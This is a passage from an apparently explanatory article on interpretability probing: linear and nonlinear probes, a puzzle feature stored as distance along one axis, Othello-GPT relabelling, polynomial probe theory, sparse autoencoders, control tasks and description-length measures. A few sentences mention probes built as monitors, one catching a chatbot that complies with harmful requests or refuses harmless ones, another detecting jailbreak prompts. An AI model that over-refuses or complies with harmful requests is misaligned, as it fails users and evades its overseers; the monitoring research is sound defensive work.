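The paper tested this on synthetic activations with between 50 and 10,000 variables. Its preferred method, a nonlinear one called sparse coding, solves a small optimisation problem for each input to find a combination of directions that closely reproduces the activations while keeping the total strength of the directions used low. When the researchers supplied the true directions, a classifier on the recovered variables was about 97% accurate on new combinations, regardless of the number of variables. When the method had to learn the directions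 from data, it reached 92% with up to 500 variables, against 83% for a linear probe. With many more variables, it failed to learn the right directions and fell behind the linear probe.

The difference between sparse coding and linear probes almost disappears on activations from a real language model. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared the two on eight text-classification datasets, using activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Sparse coding averaged 95.8% and linear probes 95.6%. However, the test texts came from the same distribution as the training texts, and the researchers note that no public natural-language benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts from training. Their evidence that linear probes fail on new combinations therefore comes entirely from synthetic activations.

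## How can a variable be found when a linear probe misses it?

The formats of the toy layouts above were known in advance. In a real network, an experimenter whose linear probe fails has to work out which other format, if any, the variable has. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, made this problem into a competition in 2026 with *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*. It trained a small text classifier to predict eight yes/no features. After one of the classifier's layers, seven of the features lie along directions and one doesn't. Entrants had to identify the exception and describe its geometry, and more than a hundred did so correctly. BlueDot lists their names but gives no official answer, so the figures below come from entrants' analyses.

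### One feature out of eight

The classifier first uses MiniLM, a ready-made language model with fixed weights, to turn a text into 384 numbers. A five-layer MLP then turns those numbers into eight probabilities. Six cover whether the text mentions a number, a colour, a food, a country, a person or a body part, and the other two cover its sentiment and whether it is a question. Several features can be true at once. The relevant layer is the second hidden layer, which has 64 activations after its ReLU.

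The classifier gets every feature right more than 95% of the time. Its later layers receive only these 64 activations, so the activations must nearly always determine whether the text mentions a country.

For seven features, a linear probe and a small MLP probe both reach an AUC of at least 0.995. For "country", the linear probe gets 0.487 and the MLP gets 0.987. Both probes had the same texts and activations, so the gap suggests that "country" is stored in a format the linear probe can't read. An MLP can read almost any format, so its success doesn't show which one the model uses. Identifying the format takes more specific hypotheses, and it makes sense to start with the easiest to test.

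"Country" might be a Boolean combination of other features, with no format of its own. For example, if the label were true exactly when a text mentions a food or a person but not both, the layer would only have to represent food and person, and later layers could combine them. The labels alone are enough to test this. The seven other features form 21 pairs, and taking XOR, AND and OR of each pair gives 63 candidates. The best candidate agrees with the country label on 51.2% of texts, which is about chance. This rules out simple combinations of two features, but not of three.

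**A single centre.** A plot of the activations along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most, shows the country texts closer to the middle than the others. Assigning each text to the class with the nearer average activation is correct 49.5% of the time.

It's tempting to conclude that the country texts have no common centre, but the test could not have detected one. Call the two averages $c_1$ (country) and $c_0$ (no country). The rule compares two squared distances, and their difference is

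$$\lVert h-c_0\rVert^2-\lVert h-c_1\rVert^2 = 2(c_1-c_0)^\top h+\lVert c_0\rVert^2-\lVert c_1\rVert^2$$

The nearest-average rule compares the squared distances from an activation vector $h$ to the two class averages. The term $\lVert h\rVert^2$ appears in both distances and cancels, leaving a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, so the rule is another linear probe. If one class surrounds the other, the two averages nearly coincide and the rule is useless. A fair test would apply a threshold to the distance from one centre.

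**Vector length.** The length of the activation vector is such a distance, measured from the origin. As a score for "country", it has an AUC of 0.21. This is far enough below 0.5 to be informative, but the ranking is backwards because country texts have shorter vectors. Inverting the score gives an AUC of 0.79, the first real signal. However, length counts all 64 dimensions equally, so if only one or two of them matter, the others add noise. The origin may also be the wrong centre.

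**A quadratic surface.** Both problems go away if the experimenter fits the centre and the weight of each direction to the data. With $x$ as the coordinates of a text along the first eight principal components, the score is

$$s(x) = x^\top A x + w^\top x + b$$

where $A$ is a symmetric matrix. In practice this means giving a logistic probe the eight coordinates, their eight squares and their 28 pairwise products. It reaches an AUC of 0.973. Two components are enough for 0.86, and about twelve give 0.99. Using all 64 activations would have required 2,080 squares and products, so the reduction to a few components also keeps the probe small.

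### Reading the format from the fit

The matrix $A$ contains a description of the format, which its eigenvalues make readable. Any symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular axes $q_i$, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, such that

$$x^\top A x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i^\top x)^2$$

Each eigenvalue is the change in the score per unit of squared distance along its axis. If all are negative, the score falls in every direction from a centre, and the boundary is a closed ellipsoid with the positive cases inside. Eigenvalues of both signs give a saddle-shaped surface, as with the XOR score $-h_1h_2$, whose eigenvalues are ½ and −½. If one eigenvalue is much larger in magnitude than the rest, the score depends mostly on that axis, and the boundary is close to a pair of parallel planes.

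For "country", one eigenvalue is positive and seven are negative. The largest in magnitude is −8.47, more than three times the next. The score therefore drops mainly with distance from zero along one axis, $q_1$. Position along this axis predicts "country" with an AUC of 0.944, compared with 0.972 for all eight axes.

Mapped back into the 64-dimensional layer, $q_1$ has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the direction of the linear probe for "food". The next closest feature, "number", has a similarity of 0.38. A final check without the quadratic fit uses the squared projection on the food direction as the only input and reaches an AUC of 0.976 for "country".

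So the layer holds two variables on one axis. The sign of the projection indicates whether the text mentions a food, and a projection near zero indicates that it mentions a country. This is the sign-and-size format from the earlier toy example, in a trained network. Each of the four combinations of the food and country labels occurs between 365 and 386 times among 1,500 texts, so the network isn't relying on a correlation between them.

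The sizes of the eigenvalues depend on the units of the coordinates. Halving every value along one axis, for example, makes a coefficient on its square four times as large without changing the network. Only the numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues stay the same under every invertible change of coordinates. The single-axis test is more trustworthy than the ratio between −8.47 and the next eigenvalue, because it directly measures how much the other axes add.

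Another way to find the format is to train a projection from 64 numbers to one or two, followed by a small network that predicts "country" from those alone. One number gives an accuracy of 94.7% and two give 97.3%, about the same as a probe on the whole layer. In the two-dimensional view, country texts form small clusters around the middle and the other texts lie farther out. The angle around the middle predicts food and sentiment with about 98% accuracy but does not help predict "country". The country region is roughly an ellipse in this plane, and projecting onto the food axis alone gives a good side view of it.

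The classifier relies on this distance. Moving the activations of country texts outward in the plane changed its answer to "no country" in 99% of cases, and moving those of other texts inward changed it to "country" in 82%. These moves changed its other seven answers in about 1% of cases.

A linear probe would have found "country" one step earlier, before the ReLU. At that point the layer contains both a linear copy of the variable and the distance code. The linear copy sits almost entirely in 53 units whose values are negative for nearly every text, and the ReLU sets those values to zero. The next layer turns the distance back into a direction by adding up units that each respond on one side of a line through the plane. Repeating a linear probe just before and after the layer where it failed takes little effort, so it is worth trying before any nonlinear probe.

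BlueDot built this network to contain an exception, so the puzzle shows how to diagnose such a format but not how often one arises in ordinary training.

### Relabelling instead of a stronger probe

The Boolean hypothesis failed for "country", but a version of it settled the best-known dispute about a nonlinear format. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained the Othello-GPT of the earlier examples, which has eight layers of 512 activations, on 20 million random legal games. For each square, they trained probes to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than 26.7% on a network with random weights. The best MLP probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time, against 25.4% on random weights. They concluded that if the network represents the board, the representation has no simple linear form.

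Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same network and changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", as seen by the player to move. The lowest error rates at any layer were:

| Probe and labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear; black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP; black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
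| Linear; mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

With the new labels, a linear probe beat the MLP. The reason is the XOR-type combination noted earlier, in which a disc's colour depends on its owner and on whose turn it is. With values of 1 and −1 for the owner $m$ (mine or yours), the turn $t$ (Black's or White's) and the colour $c$ (black or white), it is a product:

$$c = m\,t$$

The network has a direction for $m$, but getting $c$ from it means multiplying $m$ by $t$, which an MLP probe can do but a linear probe can't. Nanda and colleagues did the multiplication when they wrote the labels, since anyone can tell whose turn it is from the number of moves (apart from the rare turns that a player has to skip). Training one black/white probe on Black's turns and another on White's should work equally well, because $t$ is constant within each set.

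This also explains why the failed linear probes scored as well as they did. A square is empty unless its move has appeared in the game, so a linear probe can easily detect empty squares, which make up about 53% of the total. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time, close to both linear results. In 2026, Garg confirmed that the old score reflected little else. He compared the probes with a floor, the score achievable by tracking where discs were placed and ignoring all flips. The linear probe scored 0.745 against a floor of 0.762 with black/white labels, and 0.986 against a floor of 0.803 with mine/yours labels.

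The choice of labels looks natural in hindsight. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's, not on their colours. It also found that the linear probe works even on an Othello-GPT with a single layer. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to every second move, and so collect one player's moves. They could edit the network's representation of the board by adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. After such an edit, the network's predictions averaged 0.10 errors relative to the legal moves on the edited board, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

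A linear probe can read more than the board from Othello-GPT. Nanda and colleagues also trained linear probes to detect which discs the latest move had flipped. At the best layer, these probes had an F1 score of 0.97, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) counts this finding as part of the network's linear world model. The board result is not limited to one small network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retrained seven families of language model on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and reported more direct evidence that such models learn the board.

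The directions themselves have further structure. A standard linear probe for the whole board learns 192 separate directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced them with one vector $r_s$ per square, one vector $f_c$ per state and a shared linear map $M$ from the activations to a matrix. The score for state $c$ on square $s$ is

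$$r_s^\top M(h)\, f_c$$

This score is still linear in the activations $h$, but the probe needs only 56,582 weights instead of 98,304. It reaches the same 99% accuracy, and the researchers could derive the 192 original directions from it almost exactly. The state vectors need two dimensions, one for empty against occupied and one for mine against yours. A list of separately trained directions can therefore fail to show how variables relate to each other, even when each direction scores well.

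Relabelling changes which variable the claim is about. The evidence shows that Othello-GPT has a linear format for "mine", not for "black", so Nanda and colleagues say that their results don't contradict the earlier ones. Relabelling also depends on someone thinking of the right context variable. A systematic way to search is to list the yes/no facts known about every input, such as whose turn it is, combine each with the target by XOR, and fit a linear probe to every new label. This takes much less work than inspecting an MLP. But if the list is long, some relabelling will look good by luck, so the best one needs to be checked on a fresh test set.

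### Which nonlinear probes are principled?

If no relabelling works, the experimenter has to choose among endless kinds of nonlinear probe. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, try to derive the choice from a symmetry. The last step of a language model multiplies the final activations $h$ by a matrix $\Lambda$ to get its output scores. For any invertible matrix $B$,

$$(\Lambda B^{-1})(B h) = \Lambda h$$

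so a second model with activations $Bh$ and output matrix $\Lambda B^{-1}$ behaves identically to the first. If the output also has adjustable offsets, the activations can be shifted as well, which gives $Bh + b$, an affine change of coordinates. Lee and Kondor prove the converse. If two models with equally many final activations give the same output scores on every input, those activations must be affine transforms of each other, provided that they span the whole space and the output matrices have full rank.

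A family of probes should be closed under affine changes, meaning that if $f(h)$ is an allowed probe, $f(Bh+b)$ should be allowed too. Otherwise, the family could read a variable from $h$ in one model but not from $Bh + b$ in another, even though the two models behave identically and store the same information. Lee and Kondor also require the probe to be simple. They take this to mean that the allowed functions form a finite-dimensional linear space, so every probe is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite list of functions.

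Their theorem states that only one kind of family meets both requirements. Let $V$ be a finite-dimensional linear space of continuous functions of $n$ activations that survives affine changes. Then

$$V = \{0\} \quad \text{or} \quad V = \mathcal{P}_{\le \ell}(\mathbb{R}^n)$$

where $\mathcal{P}_{\le \ell}(\mathbb{R}^n)$ is the space of all polynomials of degree at most $\ell$, for some $\ell$. Linear probes are the case $\ell = 1$ and full quadratic probes are the next step up.

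The one-dimensional case suggests why. If the family contains $|x|$, it must also contain $|x-1|$, $|x-2|$ and so on, and no finite list of functions can generate them all because each has its kink in a different place. Shifting $\sin x$ gives a combination of $\sin x$ and $\cos x$, but stretching it gives $\sin 2x$, $\sin 3x$ and so on without end. A quadratic stays quadratic when shifted or stretched, because $(ax+b)^2 = a^2x^2 + 2abx + b^2$.

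The theorem excludes some shortcuts, such as a quadratic probe that uses only the products of a few chosen neurons. Lee and Kondor tested one on synthetic data with 64 activations. When they changed the coordinates but kept the same 50 products, its R² fell to −18.3. A full quadratic probe, converted to the new coordinates by algebra, gave the same predictions as before.

A probe's polynomial degree also has to match the variable's format. On synthetic XOR data, a linear probe was 50% accurate and a quadratic probe was 100% accurate. When the labels required degree $N$, probes of degree $N-1$ stayed at chance and probes of degree $N$ were at least 98.5% accurate, for every $N$ from 2 to 8. So if a quadratic probe fails, one of higher degree might still find the variable.

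High degrees soon become unaffordable. A layer with 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million squares and products already at degree 2. Lee and Kondor therefore favour low-rank probes, the simplest of which contains a single product of two weighted sums:

$$f(h) = \alpha\,(v_1^\top h + b_1)(v_2^\top h + b_2) + w^\top h + c$$

Affine transformations also preserve this rank-1 form. The country feature in the puzzle nearly fits it when $v_1$ and $v_2$ are both the food direction and $\alpha$ is negative.

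To test such probes on language models, Lee and Kondor used agreement in number between a subject and a verb. The label is true when both are singular or both are plural, so it is an XOR turned upside down. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties and applied them to the subject token and to the verb token. This produced 60 scores per pair, from which a second probe had to predict agreement. The models were three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, and the AUCs were:

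| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-1 quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The rank-1 probe beat the linear probe by 16.8 to 20.0 points. It also beat the full quadratic probe, even though the full probe can represent everything the rank-1 probe can. The full probe, with 1,830 squares and products, overfitted and reached an AUC of at least 0.995 on its training data.

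These gains are weaker evidence about the models than they seem. The label is defined as a product, so a quadratic probe was bound to have an advantage. The subject and verb in each pair also came from different sentences, to avoid clues from a shared sentence. No run of the model contained both words, so the model had no occasion to compute whether they agree. It stored whether each word was singular or plural, and the probe combined the two. Quadratic and linear probes on the raw activations scored 20 to 32 points lower than the rank-1 probe, so the combination also needed the 30 labelled probes.

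Lee and Kondor also tried to detect when a chatbot either complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, which is an XOR-type combination of risk and refusal. The rank-1 probe had an AUC of 0.976 and the linear probe 0.906. For a monitor, it may not matter whether the model stores the product of risk and refusal or the probe computes it. But someone who wants to know what the model represents has to distinguish the two cases.

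The theorem's symmetry is exact only at the final layer, and Lee and Kondor say that middle layers, where most probing happens, may have other symmetries. The theorem also guarantees only that an equivalent probe exists in the new coordinates. Training may not find it, because penalties on large weights, such as the one in ridge regression, depend on the coordinates.

The third weakness is that the theorem excludes MLP probes, but its symmetry argument gives no reason to prefer a polynomial to an MLP. An MLP probe of fixed width also survives affine changes, because its first layer can absorb them. It fails only the second requirement, because no finite list of functions generates all such MLPs. The preference for polynomials comes from one definition of simplicity, chosen to limit the risk that a strong probe learns the task itself. The better practical argument for quadratic probes is probably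 that researchers can read their eigenvalues.

### Variables that nobody has named

So far the experimenter has known what to look for and has had labels for it. The labels are easier to do without. Lee and Kondor moved probes for toxicity, sentiment and similar properties from the language model Qwen-2.5-7B to Mistral-7B without any labels for Mistral. They ran the same unlabelled texts through both models and fitted a linear map between the parts of the activations that the probes use. On Mistral, the sentiment probe had an AUC of 0.972 and the toxicity probe 0.926, but a probe for jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) fell from 0.974 to 0.669.

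A word can also serve as a probe. Saurez and colleagues take the activations for the word "France", subtract the average over all the country names in the task, and use the result as the direction for France. A description such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" should then project strongly onto it. In Llama 3 8B, 86% to 98% of attention heads, depending on the dataset, placed class names closer on average to descriptions of the same class than to those of other classes. This is a weak test, because a head can pass it with a small difference in the averages, and accurate classification requires much more.

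Both methods still start from a named variable. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any one input:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

Training the SAE minimises $\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$, where the second term keeps most of the $z_i$ at zero. Each $z_i$, called a latent, has its own direction in the activations, given by a column of $W_d$. A person or a language model then reads the texts on which a latent is most active and tries to name what they share. SAEs can suggest variables that nobody thought to label. For instance, clustering SAE directions revealed the weekday circles in GPT-2.

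The suggestions depend on an assumption about format. Each latent in this basic design becomes active on one side of a flat boundary, so it is a linear probe with its negative scores set to zero. The country texts in the puzzle lie in the middle of an axis, so no single latent could isolate them. Two latents could cover the two ends of the axis, and a classifier could infer "country" when both are inactive. But someone who read the top texts for each latent would find texts with a food but no country for one and texts with neither for the other, and would probably not think of "country".

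SAEs can miss even variables that have a direction. In a 2024 report, Huben and colleagues found that SAEs recovered only 9 of 180 board-state features in Othello-GPT, where a linear probe reads the board almost perfectly. SAEs are trained to minimise reconstruction error, with no information about which variables matter to the experimenter, and a different set of directions may give a lower error.

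When labels exist, SAEs have shown little advantage over plain probes. In 2024, Anthropic researchers wrote in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread that SAE latents had advantages over raw activations in a few scenarios for detecting questions about biological weapons, but that raw activations were a strong baseline and possibly preferable where accuracy matters most. As Saurez and colleagues note, Kantamneni and colleagues found in 2025 that SAE latents do not consistently outperform simple linear baselines. The near tie between sparse coding and linear probes on Gemma 2 2B in 2026, described earlier, fits this pattern.

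A 2026 result on Othello-GPT is more favourable, though it concerns detection without labels. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, tried to find illegal moves from how far the activations travel between one move and the next:

$$d_t = \lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert$$

Cao and colleagues compared each distance with its average in legal games and flagged moves after which the steps became unusually short. On raw activations, this method had an AUC of about 0.68 for telling illegal moves from legal ones. When they measured the distances between SAE latents instead, the best of eight SAE designs reached about 0.75. Picking the best design requires labels, so the gain without them is probably smaller. Ordinary linear probes that they trained with labels separated legal from illegal moves accurately.

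Other methods translate activations into language. The oldest, the logit lens, multiplies a middle layer's activations by the model's output matrix as if that layer were the last. This gives every token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens serve as a rough description of the activations. The tuned lens first applies an affine map trained for that layer. Both methods are linear and produce single tokens. Newer methods feed the activations into a language model that describes them in sentences or answers questions about them. The user doesn't need to list candidate variables, and the output can express a combination of properties that no single token names.

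The drawback is that the reader is now a language model, a far more flexible probe than any polynomial. It can produce a plausible but wrong description from a hint of the topic. It is therefore best to treat a description as a hypothesis, which an experimenter can test by turning it into labels, collecting new texts and fitting the simple probes from this section. Those probes are necessary even if the description is right. For the puzzle's hidden layer, a perfect translation might be "this text mentions a country", which would not show that the layer stores this fact as a distance along the food axis.

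## When does a high score say more about the probe than about the model?

A high probe score can mislead in two ways. The probe may have learned from its training labels how to compute the variable from other information in the activations. Or the activations may be so rich that even a weighted sum of them can recover almost any variable, whether or not the model's training contributed to this.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about control tasks, uses an imaginary language to show how a probe can learn a distinction that the model doesn't make. The language has three classes of words, Q, R and S. The model treats R and S words alike, but its activations also encode which word it is reading. A probe can therefore memorise which words are R and which are S, and score well on all three classes. The post compares this to training a network to classify a camera's pictures, which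 wouldn't show that the camera had learned to classify.

### Control tasks

To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave it labels that no model could have learned beforehand. They probed ELMo, an early language model with two recurrent layers on top of its word embeddings. The variable was a word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. Their procedure was:

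1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence. "Love" might become a number in both "love is blind" and "they love it".
3. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations, with the random tags as labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.
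5. Subtract this from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random tag is fixed for each word, so a probe can succeed by recognising the word and remembering its tag, which is the kind of memorising the experimenter wants to measure. The highest possible accuracy is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. If every occurrence got a fresh random tag instead, no probe could beat chance on held-out sentences.

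| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Same MLP with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 21 on the random ones, so its advantage on the real tags could easily come from memorising. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to limit a probe at the time, but it didn't help. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

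The results were less clear for a harder variable, the word that each word depends on in the sentence's grammatical tree. Here the control task attached each word to itself, to the first word or to the last, chosen at random once for each vocabulary item. An MLP with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real trees and 93.0% on the random ones. After tuning for selectivity, an MLP with two hidden layers still scored higher than the simpler bilinear probe, 92.8% to 91.0%, but the bilinear probe was more selective. The MLP's advantage could therefore come from memorising or from grammatical information in a nonlinear format.

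Hewitt and Liang also compared layers with each other and with an untrained baseline, which is the same probe run on the same architecture with random weights. In their baseline, they randomized only the recurrent layers and kept the trained model's word embeddings.

| Activations | Linear accuracy | Linear selectivity | MLP accuracy | MLP selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent layers | 96.3% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 1.6 |
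| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 8.8 |

An MLP probe is no more accurate on the second layer than on representations from random weights. Selectivity is higher on the second layer because word identity is harder to recover from it. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe's accuracy there must come from something other than word identity, and that training produced it. This inference is reasonable but indirect. The blog post claims only that selectivity reopens the question of whether the first or the second layer represents part of speech better.

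### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between "the activations encode it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy, because they want a probe to measure total information. Their objection is much weaker if the probe is meant to measure usable information.

Their alternative is a control function $c$, which removes something from the activations $R$ before probing. The gain is the information about the variable $T$ that gets lost:

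$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

They chose a control function $c$ that replaces each token's activations with an embedding of the isolated word, so the gain measures what context adds. For part of speech, BERT's estimate exceeded the control's in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, it exceeded the control's in every language tested, but by at most 12%. They conclude that part of speech is a poor variable to probe for, because most words have the same tag nearly everywhere. The choice of variable probably matters more than the choice between a control task and a control function. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz showed in 2020 that the two criteria are almost equivalent in theory and in practice.

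A more serious problem is that accuracy on the control task doesn't depend on the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that queries a language model through prompts. It reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations can't encode a random task. That assumption fails because the random tag depends on the word, which activations do encode.

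Hewitt and Liang's numbers support this objection. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the linear probe's score on random tags, which is 75.7% on the untrained layers, 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. The probe's design is the same for all three, so the differences must come from the activations. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes on one layer, because across layers it mixes how easily a probe can read the variable with how easily it can identify the word.

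The linear probe had a selectivity of 20.6 even on untrained layers, so high selectivity isn't enough to show that the activations encode the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still takes it to show this in 2026, and presents selectivity as the standard check.

Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of words and are hard to extend to whole sentences. But experimenters can still randomise the labels while keeping the shortcut that a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for written reasoning. Its probes predict which hidden states succeed when the experimenter patches them into another run of the model. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another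 shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves only the link between position and success. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Counting the cost of the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the probe's effort directly. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they already share a trained probe $p$, the cost is

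$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i)$$

which is the probe's total cross-entropy in bits. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so Alice also has to pay for getting it to him. The description length is the sum of both costs. A probe that reaches high accuracy only by memorising thousands of arbitrary facts is expensive to send.

The simpler of their two methods, the online code, never sends the probe's weights. Alice sends a first small block of labels without any compression. She and Bob then each train the same probe from the same starting weights on that block, and Alice uses it to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With $K$ classes and blocks that end at $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the cost is

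$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels.

This rewards quick learning. For example, 1,000 yes/no labels take 1,000 bits uncompressed. If a probe guesses at chance for the first 100 labels and then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, which takes 0.152 bits per label, the total is 100 + 137 = 237 bits. A second probe that guesses for the first 500 labels before predicting equally well needs 500 + 76 = 576 bits, even though both probes have the same accuracy once trained.

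The other method, the variational code, does send the weights. It treats them as random, with a distribution $\beta$ that Alice fits and a distribution $\alpha$ that she and Bob agreed on beforehand:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\big[C(\theta)\big]$$

$C(\theta)$ is the cross-entropy in bits of a probe with weights $\theta$, summed over all the labels. The first term is the number of bits needed to send the weights. If a weight can vary widely without harming the predictions, Alice can send it less precisely, which takes fewer bits. Fitting $\beta$ also prunes units that the probe doesn't need.

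Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives results for the online code, and the variational code showed the same pattern.

| ELMo activations | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
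| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

On the model's first layer, probe accuracy differs by less than 6 points between real and random tags, but the code for the random tags is more than five times as long. After pruning, the probe's two hidden layers had 55 and 35 units left for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. Code length was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. The model's first layer always ranked above its second by code length, but their order by accuracy changed with the seed.

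Probes on word embeddings predict random tags more accurately than real ones, because a random tag depends only on the word, which the embedding identifies, while a real tag can depend on context, which the embedding lacks. Voita and Titov count this result as a failure of accuracy as a measure, but it's hard to call it an error, since the accuracies correctly reflect what the embeddings contain. Code length instead measures how hard the rule is to learn.

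The same study compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the embeddings had random weights. For part of speech, the online code took 462 kbit on the embeddings, 294 on the random layers and 192 on the trained first layer. The random layers therefore gave 62% of the reduction that the trained layer gave, presumably because they mix neighbouring words into each token's activations and so give the probe some context. For the type of a phrase, such as noun phrase or verb phrase, the figures were 1,149, 1,081 and 570 kbit, so the random layers gave only 12% of the reduction. Training evidently matters far more for phrases. The accuracies, in the same order, support the same conclusion here: 91.3%, 95.7% and 97.8% for part of speech, and 75.9%, 77.6% and 86.4% for phrases. An experimenter who reports all three accuracies may not need description lengths.

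Description length can also mislead, because its ranking of layers can depend on the amount of data. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) found that ELMo's lowest layer had the shortest code on a small dataset, but not on a larger one. The code length mostly reflects how quickly the probe starts learning when there are few labels, and how good the probe eventually becomes when there are many. It also still depends on the probe's design. Another remedy, which Belinkov's review attributes to a second 2020 paper by Pimentel and others, is to report accuracy against complexity for a range of probes.

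### Activations that are rich enough for anything

A linear probe can be highly selective and still say little about what a model has learned. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why with a classical result about random features. A random feature is a fixed function of the input with randomly chosen settings, such as a cosine wave with a random direction and frequency. Write it as $\psi_\omega(x)$, where $\omega$ stands for the settings. Many smooth variables $z(x)$ are weighted averages over all possible features:

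$$z(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\big]$$

A network with $d$ random features has a sample of them, and the sample average approximates the full one:

$$\hat z(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\beta(\omega_i)\,\psi_{\omega_i}(x)$$

This is a weighted sum of the features, so a linear probe can compute it. The expected squared error is at most $K^2R^2/d$, where $d$ is the number of sampled features, $K$ bounds the size of a feature, and $R$ is larger for less smooth variables. Doubling the number of features therefore halves the bound. The bound holds even if no feature was trained to carry information about $z$.

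A control task wouldn't reveal the problem. Arbitrary labels aren't smooth, so a linear probe would do badly on them and well on the real variable, and its selectivity would be high.

Kutluozen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of activations from which a linear probe can read the same variables. In what they call a linear world model, the variables account for most of the variation in the activations, which form a nearly flat image of the variables. In a kernel machine, the activations form a large, curved arrangement that varies mostly for other reasons, and the variables are one of many things a probe can read from it. They propose three measurements to tell the two kinds apart.

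Reverse predictivity swaps the probe's input and output. Instead of predicting the variables $z$ from the activations $f$, it predicts all the activations from the variables with the best linear map $W$ and offset $\mu$:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x) - Wz(x) - \mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E}f\rVert^2}$$

Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated activations with equal variance, and two of them are the two variables of interest. A linear probe predicts both variables perfectly, so the ordinary (forward) R² is 1, but the reverse R² is 2/100 = 0.02.

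Two variables can't account for all the variation in 100 such activations, so the score needs a ceiling. A linear image of $r$ independent variables has at most $r$ dimensions. It can't capture more variance than the top $r$ principal components do:

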